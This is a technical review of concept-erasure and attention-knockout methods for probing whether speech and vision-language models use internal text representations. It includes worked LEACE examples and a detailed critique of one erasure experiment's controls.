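Suppose the states have only two dimensions, half the recordings name France and half name Japan, and the label is $+2$ for France and $-2$ for Japan. The states have mean zero and

$$\Sigma_{XX} = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_{XZ} = \begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

The average state is then $(1, 0.5)$ for France and $(-1, -0.5)$ for Japan.

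Whitening halves the first coordinate, which turns $(2,1)$ into $(1,1)$. Projecting out $(1,1)$ and unwhitening gives

$$P^* = \begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&-1\\-\tfrac14&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix sends $(2,1)$ to $(0,0)$. Both class averages are multiples of $(2,1)$, so it sends them to zero too, and a linear predictor can no longer learn to distinguish the classes. The matrix leaves $(2,-1)$ unchanged.

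An orthogonal projection along $(2,1)$ also makes the averages equal, but it moves $(2,-1)$ to $(0.8,-1.6)$. LEACE shifts a state $(x_1, x_2)$ by $-(s, s/2)$, where $s = x_1/2 + x_2$. The variance of $s$ is 2, so the mean squared change is $2 \times 1.25 = 2.5$. The orthogonal projection removes all the variance along $(2,1)$, which is $(4\cdot4 + 1\cdot1)/5 = 3.4$. LEACE keeps 2.5 of the total variance of 5, and the orthogonal projection keeps 1.6.

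Both erasers move the states along $(2,1)$ until they reach a line. LEACE moves them less on average because its line, through $(2,-1)$, is closer to the horizontal axis, along which the states vary most. Coding the countries as 1 and 0 instead of $+2$ and $-2$ would shorten $\Sigma_{XZ}$ without changing its direction, so both erasers would stay the same.

### Exactly what LEACE guarantees

On the data used to fit LEACE, no predictor of the form $b + Mx$ has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor, for any loss that is convex in the prediction.

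Accuracy is not a convex loss. For example, a single coordinate could take the values $-1$, $-1$ and $2$ for France, and $1$, $1$ and $-2$ for Japan. Both averages are zero, yet a cut-off at zero classifies four of the six states correctly. Logistic regression fitted to these states would give the coordinate zero weight, but another method might find that cut-off.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that the guarantee may also fail on new data, because LEACE estimates the averages and covariances from a sample. Either limit could explain why a classifier in Dobrzeniecka and colleagues' experiment still identified 14.3% of dependency roles after LEACE, compared with 11.4% for always guessing the most common role.

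Another problem arises when the erased label is related to the task. Suppose the task is to sort news reports by topic, and 80% of reports containing the word "shares" are about business, compared with 20% of the others. If an eraser made the average representations of reports with and without "shares" equal within each topic, the overall averages would still differ by 0.6 times the gap between the topics. LEACE forces this overall difference to zero, so either the linear information about the topic is also lost, or "shares" remains readable among reports on the same topic.

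He and colleagues prove that this conflict arises for any two related yes-or-no labels. They tested LEACE on four vision models and 85 pairs of face attributes, and in all four models the erased attribute was still detectable among pictures with the same task label. In a test of internal text, erasing "shares" could therefore make a speech model worse at sorting news by removing information about the topic, even if the model never used the word.

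They also propose a variant that equalises the averages within each task label. In their test on chest X-rays, it recovered most of the task accuracy lost with LEACE. It could help distinguish the loss of a word from the loss of an answer the model has already computed.

### Which labels stand for text

Concept erasure needs labels, so the researcher has to choose a label that stands for "text." Erasing the identity of the spoken word, which seems the natural choice, can remove too much, because LEACE deletes up to $k-1$ directions for $k$ classes. With a list of 5,000 words, it could delete every dimension of a 4,096-dimensional state, whereas with a list of 30 countries it deletes at most 29.

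Erasing word identity also erases meaning. Any property $g$ that depends only on the word, such as the continent a country is on, is a weighted sum of the entries of $Z$, so its covariance with the state vanishes too:

$$\text{Cov}(X, g(Z)) = \sum_j g(j)\,\text{Cov}(X, Z_j) = 0$$

After LEACE removes the country's name, a linear predictor can't recover its continent or capital either. A model with a semantic hub and no internal words could then fail as badly as one with an internal transcript. A test with word labels can show that the model needs information about which country the speaker named, but not that it represents the country as a word.

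Character labels are closer to text in the strict sense. If each position is labeled with the letter spoken at that moment, LEACE removes about 26 directions and makes the average state for "f" equal to the average for "r". This labeling requires precise timing, and the erasure may not remove information about the word, because a state can represent "France" as a single unit along directions unrelated to the current letter.

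Character counts need no timing information, since one list of 26 numbers describes a whole recording. But they ignore order, so "Mali" and "mail" get the same label. They also rise with the length of the utterance, so erasing them removes some information about duration as well as spelling. Dividing each count by the total number of letters reduces this problem. For numerical labels like these, the guarantee covers only linear regression with squared error.

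Whether erasing spelling labels preserves the words' meaning depends on how many different words there are. A weighted sum of 26 letter counts can't match every property of several hundred words, so most of their meaning should survive. With only 20 countries, the counts will probably be enough to identify each one, in which case erasing them removes exactly what erasing the names would.

### Layers, positions and the mean

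An eraser fitted to one layer may fail at the next, because the intervention changes all later states. To erase a label throughout a model, Belrose and colleagues use a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They fit LEACE to the first layer, apply it, run the altered states through that layer, fit a new eraser to the result, and repeat through the last layer.

They scrubbed parts of speech from several text models and measured how badly each then predicted text, in bits per byte:

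| Condition | LLaMA-7B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Random directions removed | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 3.57 |
| Orthogonal projection, no mean restored | 3.24 | 4.17 |
| Guessing from word frequencies alone | 2.90 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues read this as strong evidence that language models rely heavily on parts of speech. That is plausible for LLaMA. But the scrubbed Pythia did worse than a predictor that ignores context, and losing part-of-speech information can't explain that by itself. The erasers probably also changed its states in ways that the later layers couldn't process.

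Each eraser was applied just after the normalisation at the start of a block. If it were applied before, normalisation could make the equalised class averages unequal again, because it divides each state by its own size.

In a multimodal model, the researcher also has to choose which positions to change. Erasing words at every position would damage the written question, and the model might fail only because it could no longer process its instructions. Restricting the eraser to the audio positions avoids this. But the question positions can copy information about the country in early layers, so the eraser should start at the first layer, or a second eraser should remove the country from the question positions.

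The full formula for LEACE subtracts the mean $\mu$ before projecting, which leaves the average state in place:

$$r(x) = x - W^{-1}\,\Pi\,W\,(x - \mu)$$

Leaving out $\mu$ doesn't weaken the guarantee, since adding the same vector to every state adds no information about the label. But it can change the states far more than necessary. If the mean in the two-dimensional example were $(10,5)$ instead of zero, multiplying the states by $P^*$ alone would raise the mean squared change from 2.5 to 127.5. Huang and Wang found that image states share a large common component, so this could happen in practice.

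### When nothing counts as absent

Erasing a symptom from a description of an illness makes sense because a patient can lack the symptom, but the country in a question about capitals has no such default. LEACE moves the average states for France, Japan and the other countries to the same point, which may correspond to an unspecified country or to a mixture that never occurred in training. Similarly, an erased letter count resembles an average count rather than a count of zero.

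In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) ran LEACE on only one of their three datasets, in which models diagnose diseases from forum posts and the absence of a symptom has a clear meaning. The benchmark changes a symptom and rewrites the post to match, so the symptom's real effect on the diagnosis is known. The effects estimated with LEACE were in the right order 46% of the time, about as often as guesses would be. A method that compared each post with similar posts reached 75%. So even in this setting, deleting a concept from the hidden states can be a poor guide to what happens when the concept is missing from the input.

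For speech, a sensible reference is a recording in which silence replaces the country's name. If the model responds to the erased states as it does to the silence, for instance by outputting a question about which country the speaker meant, erasure probably had nearly the same effect as leaving the name out. If the model outputs gibberish, the drop in accuracy provides little evidence about whether it uses words internally.

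### Information that a linear eraser misses

Suppose the states for France lie at $-3$ and $3$ in equal numbers, while those for Japan lie at 0. The two countries' averages are already equal, so LEACE changes nothing. But squaring the coordinate separates the countries perfectly, and the feed-forward network in the next layer can closely approximate that operation.

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, therefore try to match the whole distribution of each class instead of just its average. Their method, LEOPARD, learns an orthogonal projection that minimises the maximum mean discrepancy between the classes:

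$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y)$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are projected states from one class, $y$ and $y'$ are from the other, and $k$ is a similarity score that falls from one towards zero as two states move apart. The discrepancy is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Training may still leave small differences between the two classes' averages, so the researchers also offer a version that runs LEACE first and then LEOPARD on what remains.

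LEOPARD reportedly erases concepts better than earlier nonlinear methods, but it was tested on attributes such as gender in finished text embeddings, not on states in the middle of a running model. The researcher chooses how many dimensions to keep, and keeping fewer removes the concept more thoroughly but also removes more of the other information. A test that uses LEOPARD to rule out nonlinear leaks may therefore cause the loss of other information that LEACE was meant to avoid.

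*MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) still describes general nonlinear erasure as an open challenge. Its method uses a classifier to guess each state's class, then applies a separate nonlinear map to each class so that all the classes end up with the same bell-shaped distribution. Each map is reversible, so in principle no information is lost within a class. Wrong guesses send states through the wrong map, which limits how closely the class distributions can match.

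The erased states no longer look like ordinary hidden states, so a backbone probably couldn't continue computing from them. Because the maps are reversible, they may be more useful for replacing a concept than for erasing it. Applying the France map to a France state, then the inverse of the Japan map, gives an estimate of the same state with Japan in place of France, which the later layers might be able to process.

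EleutherAI warns that a variant of LEACE that uses each example's correct label during erasure can increase the nonlinear information about that label. For example, suppose a coordinate takes only whole numbers and averages 2.3 for France and 1.8 for Japan. Subtracting each country's average from its examples makes the averages equal, but the digits after the decimal point then always identify the country.

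Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can remove all nonlinear information without destroying much else, unless someone knows in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, a state could hold the label in encrypted form.

### When later layers rebuild what was erased

Even a perfect eraser removes information only at the point where it is applied. If researchers erase word information at layer 10 of a speech model, information about the sound remains, and layer 11 may recompute the word information from it.

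*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (Zhang, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) reports an effect of this kind in AION-1, a twelve-block model that processes images and brightness measurements of galaxies. The model's states helped to predict redshift, a measure of a galaxy's distance. The researchers used LEACE to erase a single number, a measure of how spread out each galaxy looks, from the output of the first block. A linear probe explained 90.3% of the variance in that number before the erasure and none afterwards. After the attention step of the second block, a new probe explained 90.9%, compared with 91.2% in the untouched model.

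The erasure still reduced the share of variance in redshift that a probe could explain at the end of the encoder by 5.4 points, compared with 1.1 points for an eraser fitted to shuffled labels. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the recovered information doesn't fully replace what they erased. Testing only whether redshift was readable in the second block would have missed this effect.

The second block may have recovered the property from information left after the erasure instead of computing it again. Zhang and colleagues measured the erasure on the average over all of a galaxy's positions, and individual positions could have kept linear information that cancelled out in that average. Attention weights positions unequally, so it could have made that information detectable again. Erasing character counts from the average state of a recording carries the same risk. In either case, unchanged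 answers after erasure at one layer don't show that the model can do without the property, so the researcher needs to run the probe again in every later layer.

### An erasure that changed almost nothing

A model cannot rebuild erased information if no layers follow the eraser. In *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?*, Han, Moon and colleagues (2026) applied an eraser after the final layer of MetaCLIP-2 and SigLIP-2. These models turn captions and pictures into vectors so that a matching pair lies close together. Both match pictures with captions far less well in languages such as Swahili and Bengali than in English. One possible explanation was that strong information about the caption's language crowds out its content in the vectors.

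A linear classifier choosing among 13 languages identified a caption's language from its final vector more than 99% of the time. LEACE reduced this accuracy to between 3% and 5%, below the 7.7% expected from guessing. Han and colleagues had fitted the eraser on captions from a different collection, so the result is also a rare check that the erasure carries over to new data.

The share of pictures for which the right caption ranked first barely moved:

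| | MetaCLIP-2, high-resource | MetaCLIP-2, low-resource | SigLIP-2, high-resource | SigLIP-2, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.1% | 44.1% | 63.3% | 21.7% |
| After LEACE | 77.5% | 43.0% | 64.0% | 21.6% |
| 12 random directions removed | 78.2% | 43.6% | 63.0% | 21.8% |

No figure changed by more than 1.5 points, and the random control produced similar changes. Iterative projection with up to 128 directions didn't improve matching in the low-resource languages either, although the language could still be identified 37% to 50% of the time afterward.

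This null result is easier to interpret than most from erasure because the model compares captions with pictures by the angle between their vectors, with no further network that could decode the language from a nonlinear pattern. Han and colleagues leave open whether nonlinear information about the language affects the vectors in some other way, because their attempt to erase it was inconclusive.

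The result applies only to the final vector. Replacing one state a few blocks earlier with its counterpart from an English caption sharply improved matching in the low-resource languages. So a caption's language does affect how well the model matches it, but this effect arises earlier in the model than the erasure.

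## Running an erasure test and judging its result

After the eraser changes its states, a speech model still has to finish its computation and write a reply, unlike a caption encoder edited after its final layer. Billa ran an erasure test on Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio, and the accuracy of both models fell almost to zero. He concludes that they need their internal text, but accuracy this low probably means that the erasure broke something else.

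### Nine erasers at once

Billa fitted a LEACE eraser at each of nine layers (0, 4, 8, 12, 16, 20, 24, 28 and 31) and applied all nine together. The erasers ran on every forward pass, including the ones that generate the answer, so that the model couldn't recover the erased information from an unedited layer. He left out the step in which LEACE restores the average state, because that average came from audio positions and applying it to generated text made the models collapse.

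"Text" has no obvious label, so he tried three: the first word of the utterance (159 directions to erase), the character his CTC probe assigned to each position (49 directions), and how often each character occurs in the utterance (48 directions). For comparison, he erased loudness and pitch (2 directions) and a random set of 159 directions. The table shows accuracy in percent on 1,000 items per task, or 690 for MUStARD. The bottom row shows the expected accuracy of uniform guessing.

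| Model | Erased | AG News | SST-2 | CommonsenseQA | MELD | MUStARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultravox | Nothing | 82.9 | 86.1 | 70.4 | 40.8 | 57.2 |
| Ultravox | First word | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Ultravox | Character at each position | 9.0 | 63.8 | 44.9 | 3.1 | 32.5 |
| Ultravox | Character counts | 5.9 | 19.4 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 34.5 |
| Ultravox | Loudness and pitch | 70.0 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.7 | 53.2 |
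| Ultravox | Random directions | 78.9 | 84.6 | 58.6 | 18.9 | 51.2 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Nothing | 80.6 | 83.0 | 63.6 | 43.5 | 52.8 |
| Qwen2-Audio | First word | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Character at each position | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.1 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Character counts | 20.1 | 35.5 | 6.5 | 4.1 | 15.5 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Loudness and pitch | 75.1 | 79.1 | 57.1 | 25.5 | 50.0 |
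| Qwen2-Audio | Random directions | 74.0 | 79.5 | 51.0 | 19.1 | 50.0 |
| – | Guessing | 25.0 | 50.0 | 20.0 | 14.3 | 50.0 |

Billa takes the contrast between the first-word and random rows as proof that text directions are causally necessary. In the two character rows, erasing the character at each position degrades Qwen2-Audio more than erasing the character counts does, while the reverse is usually true for Ultravox. He infers that Qwen2-Audio keeps its text aligned with the sound and Ultravox spreads its text out.

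He acknowledges that LEACE and his probes cover only linear information, that he examined only two of the four speech models, and that synthesised speech may exaggerate the effect of erasing loudness and pitch. He also warns against relying on MELD, where random erasure alone halves the accuracy.

### A score of zero is too low

Ultravox scored 0.0% on 1,000 reviews from SST-2, which has two possible labels. If it had lost all the spoken words but still replied "positive" or "negative", it would have scored near 50%. Picking the wrong label every time would require knowing the sentiment, so the model almost certainly gave no valid labels. The same reasoning applies to AG News, where guessing gives 25%.

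This objection is an inference from Billa's accuracies, and a count of the invalid replies could refute it. He reports only how many replies were right. That number mixes two quantities, the share $v$ of replies that name a valid label and the accuracy $a$ among those replies:

$$\text{accuracy} = v \times a$$

Ultravox scored 19.4% on SST-2 after erasure of the character counts. It could get that score by naming a valid label for 39% of the reviews and guessing every time, or by naming a valid label for only 23% and judging those reviews as well as it did before. In the second case, the erasure would not have affected the model's understanding of the reviews.

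The content did survive in one row, where Ultravox still scored 63.8% on SST-2 after the character at each position was erased, so most of its replies were valid and it kept some information about sentiment. Its erasers may have had bad labels, because the labels came from the character probe, which had recovered far less of the text in Ultravox than in Qwen2-Audio at most layers. The difference between the models' character rows could therefore reflect how well the probe worked rather than a difference in how they store text.

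### An eraser fitted to sound and applied to writing

If a model stops producing labels, the most likely reason is that the erasers also changed the written positions. Billa applied them while the model generated its answer, and he describes no exemption for the written instruction. The model may then lose its instructions and also be unable to write "positive", even if it has computed that answer.

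For example, if layer 31 is the last layer, its states at the audio positions can't affect the answer because no later layer uses them. An eraser there can act only through the end of the prompt and the generated words, where it changes the vector that the output matrix turns into the next token. It therefore removes nothing from the model's processing of the speech.

LEACE can be much harsher on written positions than on the ones it was fitted to. It whitens the states first, which enlarges the directions where audio states hardly vary. Suppose audio states have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 0.1 along another, and that after whitening the label is related equally to both. The eraser, without the average, is then

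$$P^* = \begin{pmatrix}0.5&-50\\-0.005&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The eraser sends an audio state such as $(10, 0.1)$ to zero, as intended. But a text state may have a large value on the second axis. The eraser sends $(10, 5)$, for example, to $(-245, 2.45)$, which is 22 times longer and points almost the opposite way along the first axis. Later normalisation would fix the length but not the direction.

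We don't know whether anything this extreme happened in Ultravox, but anyone with the erasers could check by comparing the states at written positions before and after erasure. Billa had already seen one such mismatch wreck the models, when he restored the audio average at text positions. His random control couldn't reveal the problem, because removing a random subspace is an orthogonal projection, which never lengthens a vector.

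The nine erasers may also be a poor fit for the audio. If he fitted them all to states from undisturbed runs, the eraser at layer 8 received states that the erasers at layers 0 and 4 had already changed, and the LEACE guarantee no longer held. Concept scrubbing, as in *LEACE*, would avoid this. The model could also have rebuilt the erased information in the three unedited layers between most pairs of erasers. So the erasure could have been both incomplete for speech and destructive for writing.

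### First words are an odd stand-in for text

The eraser targeting the identity of the first word did the most damage, even though it was the least relevant to the tasks. Accuracy on AG News fell from 82.9% to 0.0%. The first word of a news item is often something like "the", which is little help in telling a business story from a sports story, so removing only that word's identity should barely affect topic classification.

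The small number of examples may be part of the explanation. If Billa fitted the eraser on the same 1,000 utterances as his probes, each first word had about six utterances on average. Six sentences that begin with "oil" also differ from the rest in topic, length and voice. With so few examples, the difference between their average state and that of the other sentences will largely reflect these accidental differences, and LEACE removes it whatever its cause.

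Shuffling the labels would test this directly. The researcher assigns the first words to the utterances at random, fits a new eraser and applies it in the same way. The new eraser removes as many directions as the original and fits the same kind of chance correlations, but its labels have no connection to the real first words. If accuracy still falls to zero, the original collapse isn't evidence that the model uses text.

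### Counting directions does not match the damage

The random control removed as many directions as the first-word eraser, but this is a weak match because the two sets can remove very different amounts of the state. Erasing 159 random directions from a 4,096-dimensional state removes on average 159/4,096, or 3.9%, of its squared length. Erasing directions chosen because they covary with a label can remove far more, since directions that vary a lot tend to covary with many things.

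In Billa's results, the loudness and pitch erasers removed two directions and lowered Ultravox's scores by 12.9 points on AG News, 15.7 on SST-2 and 19.6 on CommonsenseQA. Removing 159 random directions lowered them by only 4.0, 1.5 and 11.8 points. A control that removes the same number of directions as an eraser therefore doesn't necessarily do the same amount of damage.

Random erasure also lowered scores on CommonsenseQA, by 12 points for Ultravox and 13 for Qwen2-Audio. CommonsenseQA is a text-sufficient task, yet Billa calls the effect of random erasure on such tasks negligible, citing AG News and SST-2. On MELD, erasing random directions lowered Qwen2-Audio's score by 24.4 points, more than the 18.0 points it lost when loudness and pitch were erased. Billa suggests, based on the 18.0-point drop, that the model makes some use of acoustic information.

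A better control would move the states as far as the eraser does, matched separately for audio and written positions. It would also use several random draws, because a single draw may include or miss an important direction by chance.

### When loudness and spelling share directions

Erasing loudness and pitch also made Qwen2-Audio's text harder to decode. At layer 8, the share of characters that Billa's probe could recover fell from 0.49 by up to 0.25. Two concepts are entangled when removing one from the states damages the other like this.

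Billa locates the entanglement in Qwen2-Audio's cross-attention, which the public code doesn't bear out. Speech itself offers a simpler explanation. Vowels are usually louder than "f" or "s", and sounds like "s" have no pitch at all, so loudness and pitch carry information about letters before any model is involved. If the correlation between loudness and a letter label is $r$, then once all linear information about loudness is gone, a linear readout can explain at most

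$$R^2 \le 1 - r^2$$

of the variance in that label. The reason is that the readout can no longer correlate with loudness, so it can capture only the part of the label that loudness doesn't predict. With $r = 0.6$ the ceiling is 64%, even in a model that stores loudness and letters along entirely separate directions.

In Ultravox, the same erasure changed text decodability by less than 0.03. The probe had decoded very little text from Ultravox's early layers before the erasure, so decodability could hardly fall, and the small change doesn't show better separation.

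Because character and acoustic information are entangled, an eraser for characters will also remove some loudness and pitch information, and the model might fail on a task such as MELD because it lacks that information. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) proposes two checks that would catch this. Completeness is whether a separate probe, trained to validate the erasure, can no longer recover the erased property. Selectivity is whether such probes still give the same predictions for other properties. The acoustic eraser in Qwen2-Audio clearly fails on selectivity.

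The proposed standard for complete removal is that the probe assigns every label the same probability, which LEACE isn't designed to achieve. When classes are unequal, the label frequencies are a fairer target. If 90% of the examples have one label, a probe fitted to perfectly erased states should assign that label a probability of 90%.

To test whether the overlap between loudness and text comes from the model or only from the audio, one could synthesise the same sentences with constant loudness and flat pitch. If erasing the loudness directions still garbles the text, the model itself represents loudness and text in overlapping directions.

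### Repairing the test

Suppose again that the recording asks for the capital of France and a written instruction tells the model to answer. The eraser should remove information about which country was named, and only at the audio positions. It should be applied from the first layer on and refit at each layer.

An edit can be restricted to chosen audio positions. *From Semantics to Readout* (2026) did this in a version of Qwen2.5-Omni fine-tuned to find when an event occurs in a recording. At selected positions, the researchers replaced a layer's output with its input, which cancels whatever the layer would have added there. At layer 16, editing the positions within the time window that the model had originally predicted worsened the result for 39 of 100 recordings, compared with 13 when they edited the same number of randomly chosen audio positions. The real gap is probably wider, because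 in 17 of the recordings the predicted window covered all the audio, so both edits changed the same positions.

(That edit removes one layer's contribution, though, not a concept. It locates the positions that matter without identifying what they hold.)

Leaving the written positions alone doesn't guarantee sensible replies. *Do We Need Distinct Representations for Every Speech Token?* (2026) removed or merged audio positions inside Qwen2-Audio and scored its transcripts. The usual word error rate has no upper limit, because a model that rambles keeps adding wrong words. The researchers therefore also capped the errors $E_i$ in each transcript at the number of words $N_i$ in the correct one:

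$$\text{cWER} = \frac{\sum_i \min(E_i, N_i)}{\sum_i N_i}$$

Forty errors on a ten-word sentence count as 400% in the usual score and 100% in the capped one. The two scores differed widely at layers 5 to 15, which suggests runaway output as well as lost words. Two of Billa's nine erasers are in that range.

For tasks with fixed labels, it helps to read the label probabilities directly instead of having the model generate an answer. On SST-2, the prediction is whichever of $p(\text{positive})$ and $p(\text{negative})$ is larger at the position where the answer would start. A model that has lost the review should score about 50%, but so should a model whose states are pure noise, which is why the sum of the two probabilities also matters. If the sum drops from 0.95 to 0.001, the model is no longer doing the sentiment task.

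Two further runs can distinguish lost content from a broken model. In the first, the eraser acts only on the written instruction and the answer, leaving the recording intact. Any drop in accuracy then reflects damage to the model, since the country came from the recording. In the second, the user types the question about France, and the eraser, still fitted on speech, acts on the typed name. If the model then answers with capitals of other countries, it represents the country along the same directions in speech and text. Those directions may encode the country's meaning rather than its name, so this result wouldn't show whether the model represents words. It would still be much stronger evidence of a link between the speech states and text than the original collapse.

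| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Valid capitals, right no more often than guesses; shuffled labels and a size-matched random edit do little | The model needs the erased information about the country |
| Mostly invalid replies | The edit broke the model, and the accuracy can't be interpreted |
| The same loss with shuffled labels | The size of the edit caused the loss |
| Normal answers, and no later probe finds the country at the audio positions | The model can answer without linearly readable information about the country there |
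| Normal answers, but a later probe finds the country again | The model rebuilt it or the eraser missed some of it, so the test is inconclusive |

*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) applied these controls at a scale not found in speech research, testing three models of electrical brain recordings on five clinical tasks. For each of 63 standard measurements, such as the power in a frequency band, the researchers checked whether a probe could read it and then erased it with a simplified relative of LEACE. They repeated the erasure with random directions, with measurements paired to the wrong recordings, and with random numbers in place of the measurements. They then used a new probe to check whether any information about the measurement remained.

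Out of 945 combinations of model, task and measurement, 847 passed the test for being readable, and 648 of those also passed the test for being used. In the other 199, the model held readable information, but erasure gave no good evidence that it needed that information. The test for use could have been stricter. It required the loss to be statistically reliable and larger than the loss from erasing random directions. Results with shuffled labels were reported but didn't count towards passing, so a measurement could pass even if shuffled labels did just as much harm.

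### Removing the ability to read signs

A photograph of a shop sign contains actual words, which makes it the closest visual equivalent of speech. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Where Vision Becomes Text*, looked for the directions that vision-language models use to read such words. They took 315 photographs, painted over the text in each, and computed how the hidden states changed:

$$\Delta h_\ell = h_\ell^{\text{original}} - h_\ell^{\text{painted over}}$$

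The main directions of these differences capture what changes when text is visible. In Qwen3-VL-4B, a single direction at layer 17 accounted for 72.9% of the variance. The researchers then projected out one to ten such directions while the model answered questions about new photographs.

Their most useful control repeated the whole procedure but painted over boxes without text, matched to the text boxes in number, size and shape. Erasing the resulting directions reduced text reading by 0.1 points, compared with 69.6 for the directions found by painting over text. Damage from the painting itself therefore can't explain the effect.

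They also tested tasks that don't require reading, which Billa's experiment lacks. The table gives accuracy before and after the removal:

| Model | Directions removed | Counting | Spatial questions | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 5, at layers 17 to 19 | 91.4% → 95.7% | 81.5% → 79.5% | 75.0% → 76.0% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 3, at layer 8 | 89.2% → 93.5% | 62.2% → 49.0% | 66.0% → 53.5% |
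| InternVL3.5-4B | 1, at layer 2 | 78.9% → 69.2% | 69.2% → 25.0% | 64.0% → 42.0% |

This removal lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's text-reading score by 56.2 points and left its other abilities almost intact. As in Billa's experiment, the projection acted on every position, including text and answer positions. But the model still counted objects correctly 95.7% of the time, so it could evidently still follow instructions and write answers. The loss of reading is therefore much more specific than anything in his results.

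In InternVL, by contrast, removing one direction lowered the text-reading score by 68.0 points and also eliminated most of the model's spatial ability. Removing five directions at the same layer reduced accuracy on the spatial questions to 4.0%. Such a low score on a multiple-choice test again suggests invalid replies. Steinberg and Gal attribute the damage to InternVL receiving all its visual information at the input, with reading and general vision still tightly entangled in its early layers.

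They also suggest that reading competes with counting for space in Qwen3-VL-4B, because counting improved when they removed the reading directions. I would consider that improvement weak evidence for competition on its own.

The paper reports the counting results twice, and the two sets of figures for the same removal differ by up to 5.6 points, more than the 4.3-point gain.

The removed directions may hold the shapes of letters rather than words. The difference between a photograph with a sign and one without includes those shapes, and a model that has lost them can't read the sign either. Typing the sign's text into the prompt and applying the same projection would help test this. The directions would serve written words in general if the model could no longer use the typed text, and would be specific to reading from pictures if it still could.

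### Replacing states with cluster centres

Instead of erasing a chosen concept, one can blur everything at once and compare how much the model suffers at image and text positions. Paruchuri, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Language*, sorted the hidden states from 2,000 photographs into 256 clusters for each kind of position. They then replaced each state $x$ with the centre $\mu_k$ of its nearest cluster:

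$$x' = \mu_k + \alpha\,(x - \mu_k), \qquad \alpha = 0$$

This keeps the rough type of each state and discards the detail. With $\alpha = 1$, nothing would change.

The test covered seven vision-language models and six multiple-choice tasks from BLINK, a benchmark of visual perception. Replacing the text states after the image lowered accuracy by 25.9 points on average, and replacing the image states lowered it by 6.5. Replacing the text states lowered accuracy more in 37 of the 42 combinations of model and task. Two models, InternVL2.5-8B and Idefics3-8B, did slightly better with blurred image states.

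The replaced text includes the question, the instructions and the answer options, and a model that can't tell what the question is will fail however well it has processed the image. The result therefore doesn't show that these models have turned the picture into text and no longer need the image. Paruchuri and colleagues make this caveat and describe the gap as a measure of relative dependence. They add that they matched neither the layers nor the amount of damage.

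MME has balanced yes-or-no questions, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%, which makes a sensible floor for an erasure test. Replacing the text states lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 85.7% to 50.0%, while replacing the image states left it at 85.8%. The researchers note that the model may have defaulted to "no" or lost a crucial part of the question, so the drop to 50.0% doesn't identify what the text states held.

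Paruchuri and colleagues replaced text at layer 12 but image states at layer 16, and this difference might explain much of the gap between the 27.2-point drop for text and the 1.4-point drop for images in their main comparison. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, blurring the image lowered the score by 21 points just before the backbone but by only 2 at layer 16, and a sweep across layers showed that the effect shrank between layers 12 and 16. Blurring the image at layer 12 would therefore probably have lowered the score by far more than 1.4 points.

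The drop between those layers could mean that the relevant image information had already been copied to the question positions. It could also mean that the later layers need only a rough version of the image states, which the cluster centres preserve. Blocking attention from the question positions to the image after layer 16 would distinguish the two, because the model's answers should not change if the copying is already complete.

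## Patching states to find the route the model uses

Blocking attention from the question to the picture would show whether a vision-language model still needs the picture after a given layer. Several researchers have used this method, called attention knockout, to trace how information from the picture reaches the answer, and their results point to different routes. Knockouts can't easily establish which route a model normally uses, because it may answer by another route when the usual one is blocked.

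### Blocking attention between positions

A knockout extends the mask $M$ that already hides later positions. To stop the target positions $T$ from attending to the source positions $S$, the researcher also sets

$$M_{ts} = -\infty \quad \text{for } s \in S \text{ and } t \in T$$

The remaining positions take over the blocked ones' share of the attention.

Neo and colleagues asked LLaVA 1.5 about objects in 100 photographs, with questions such as "What is on the bed?". They stopped the last position of the prompt, where the model predicts its answer, from attending to the patches on and right beside the object. Blocking this attention in every layer cut performance to 67% of its original level, and blocking it only in layers 15 to 24 cut it to 82%. They concluded that the last position gets information about the object directly from the image patches.

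Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, found a different route in the same family of models. Using six kinds of questions, they blocked connections between positions in nine neighbouring layers at a time and measured the relative change in the probability of the original answer. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, blocking the last position's access to the picture barely changed this probability, while blocking its access to the question lowered it by up to 30%. Blocking the question's access to the picture lowered it by about 60% on average in the first few layers, and by about another 21% around layer 10 for four of the six kinds of questions. The early drop came mainly from blocking patches outside the objects mentioned in the question, and the later one from blocking patches of the objects themselves. On this account, information from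 the picture first moves to the question positions and then from there to the last position.

Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, had InternVL2-76B describe photographs while its generated words could attend only to the prompt and to each other. The descriptions still named many of the right objects. Compared with the model's normal descriptions, they scored 0.4 on F1, which penalises both missing and invented objects. Harmless knockouts scored about 0.8, so 0.4 is roughly half of the realistic maximum. When the researchers instead stopped the prompt from attending to the photograph, the model produced no meaningful description and scored zero. As with erasure, this zero may mean that the intervention broke the model.

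### Why removal can't show ordinary use

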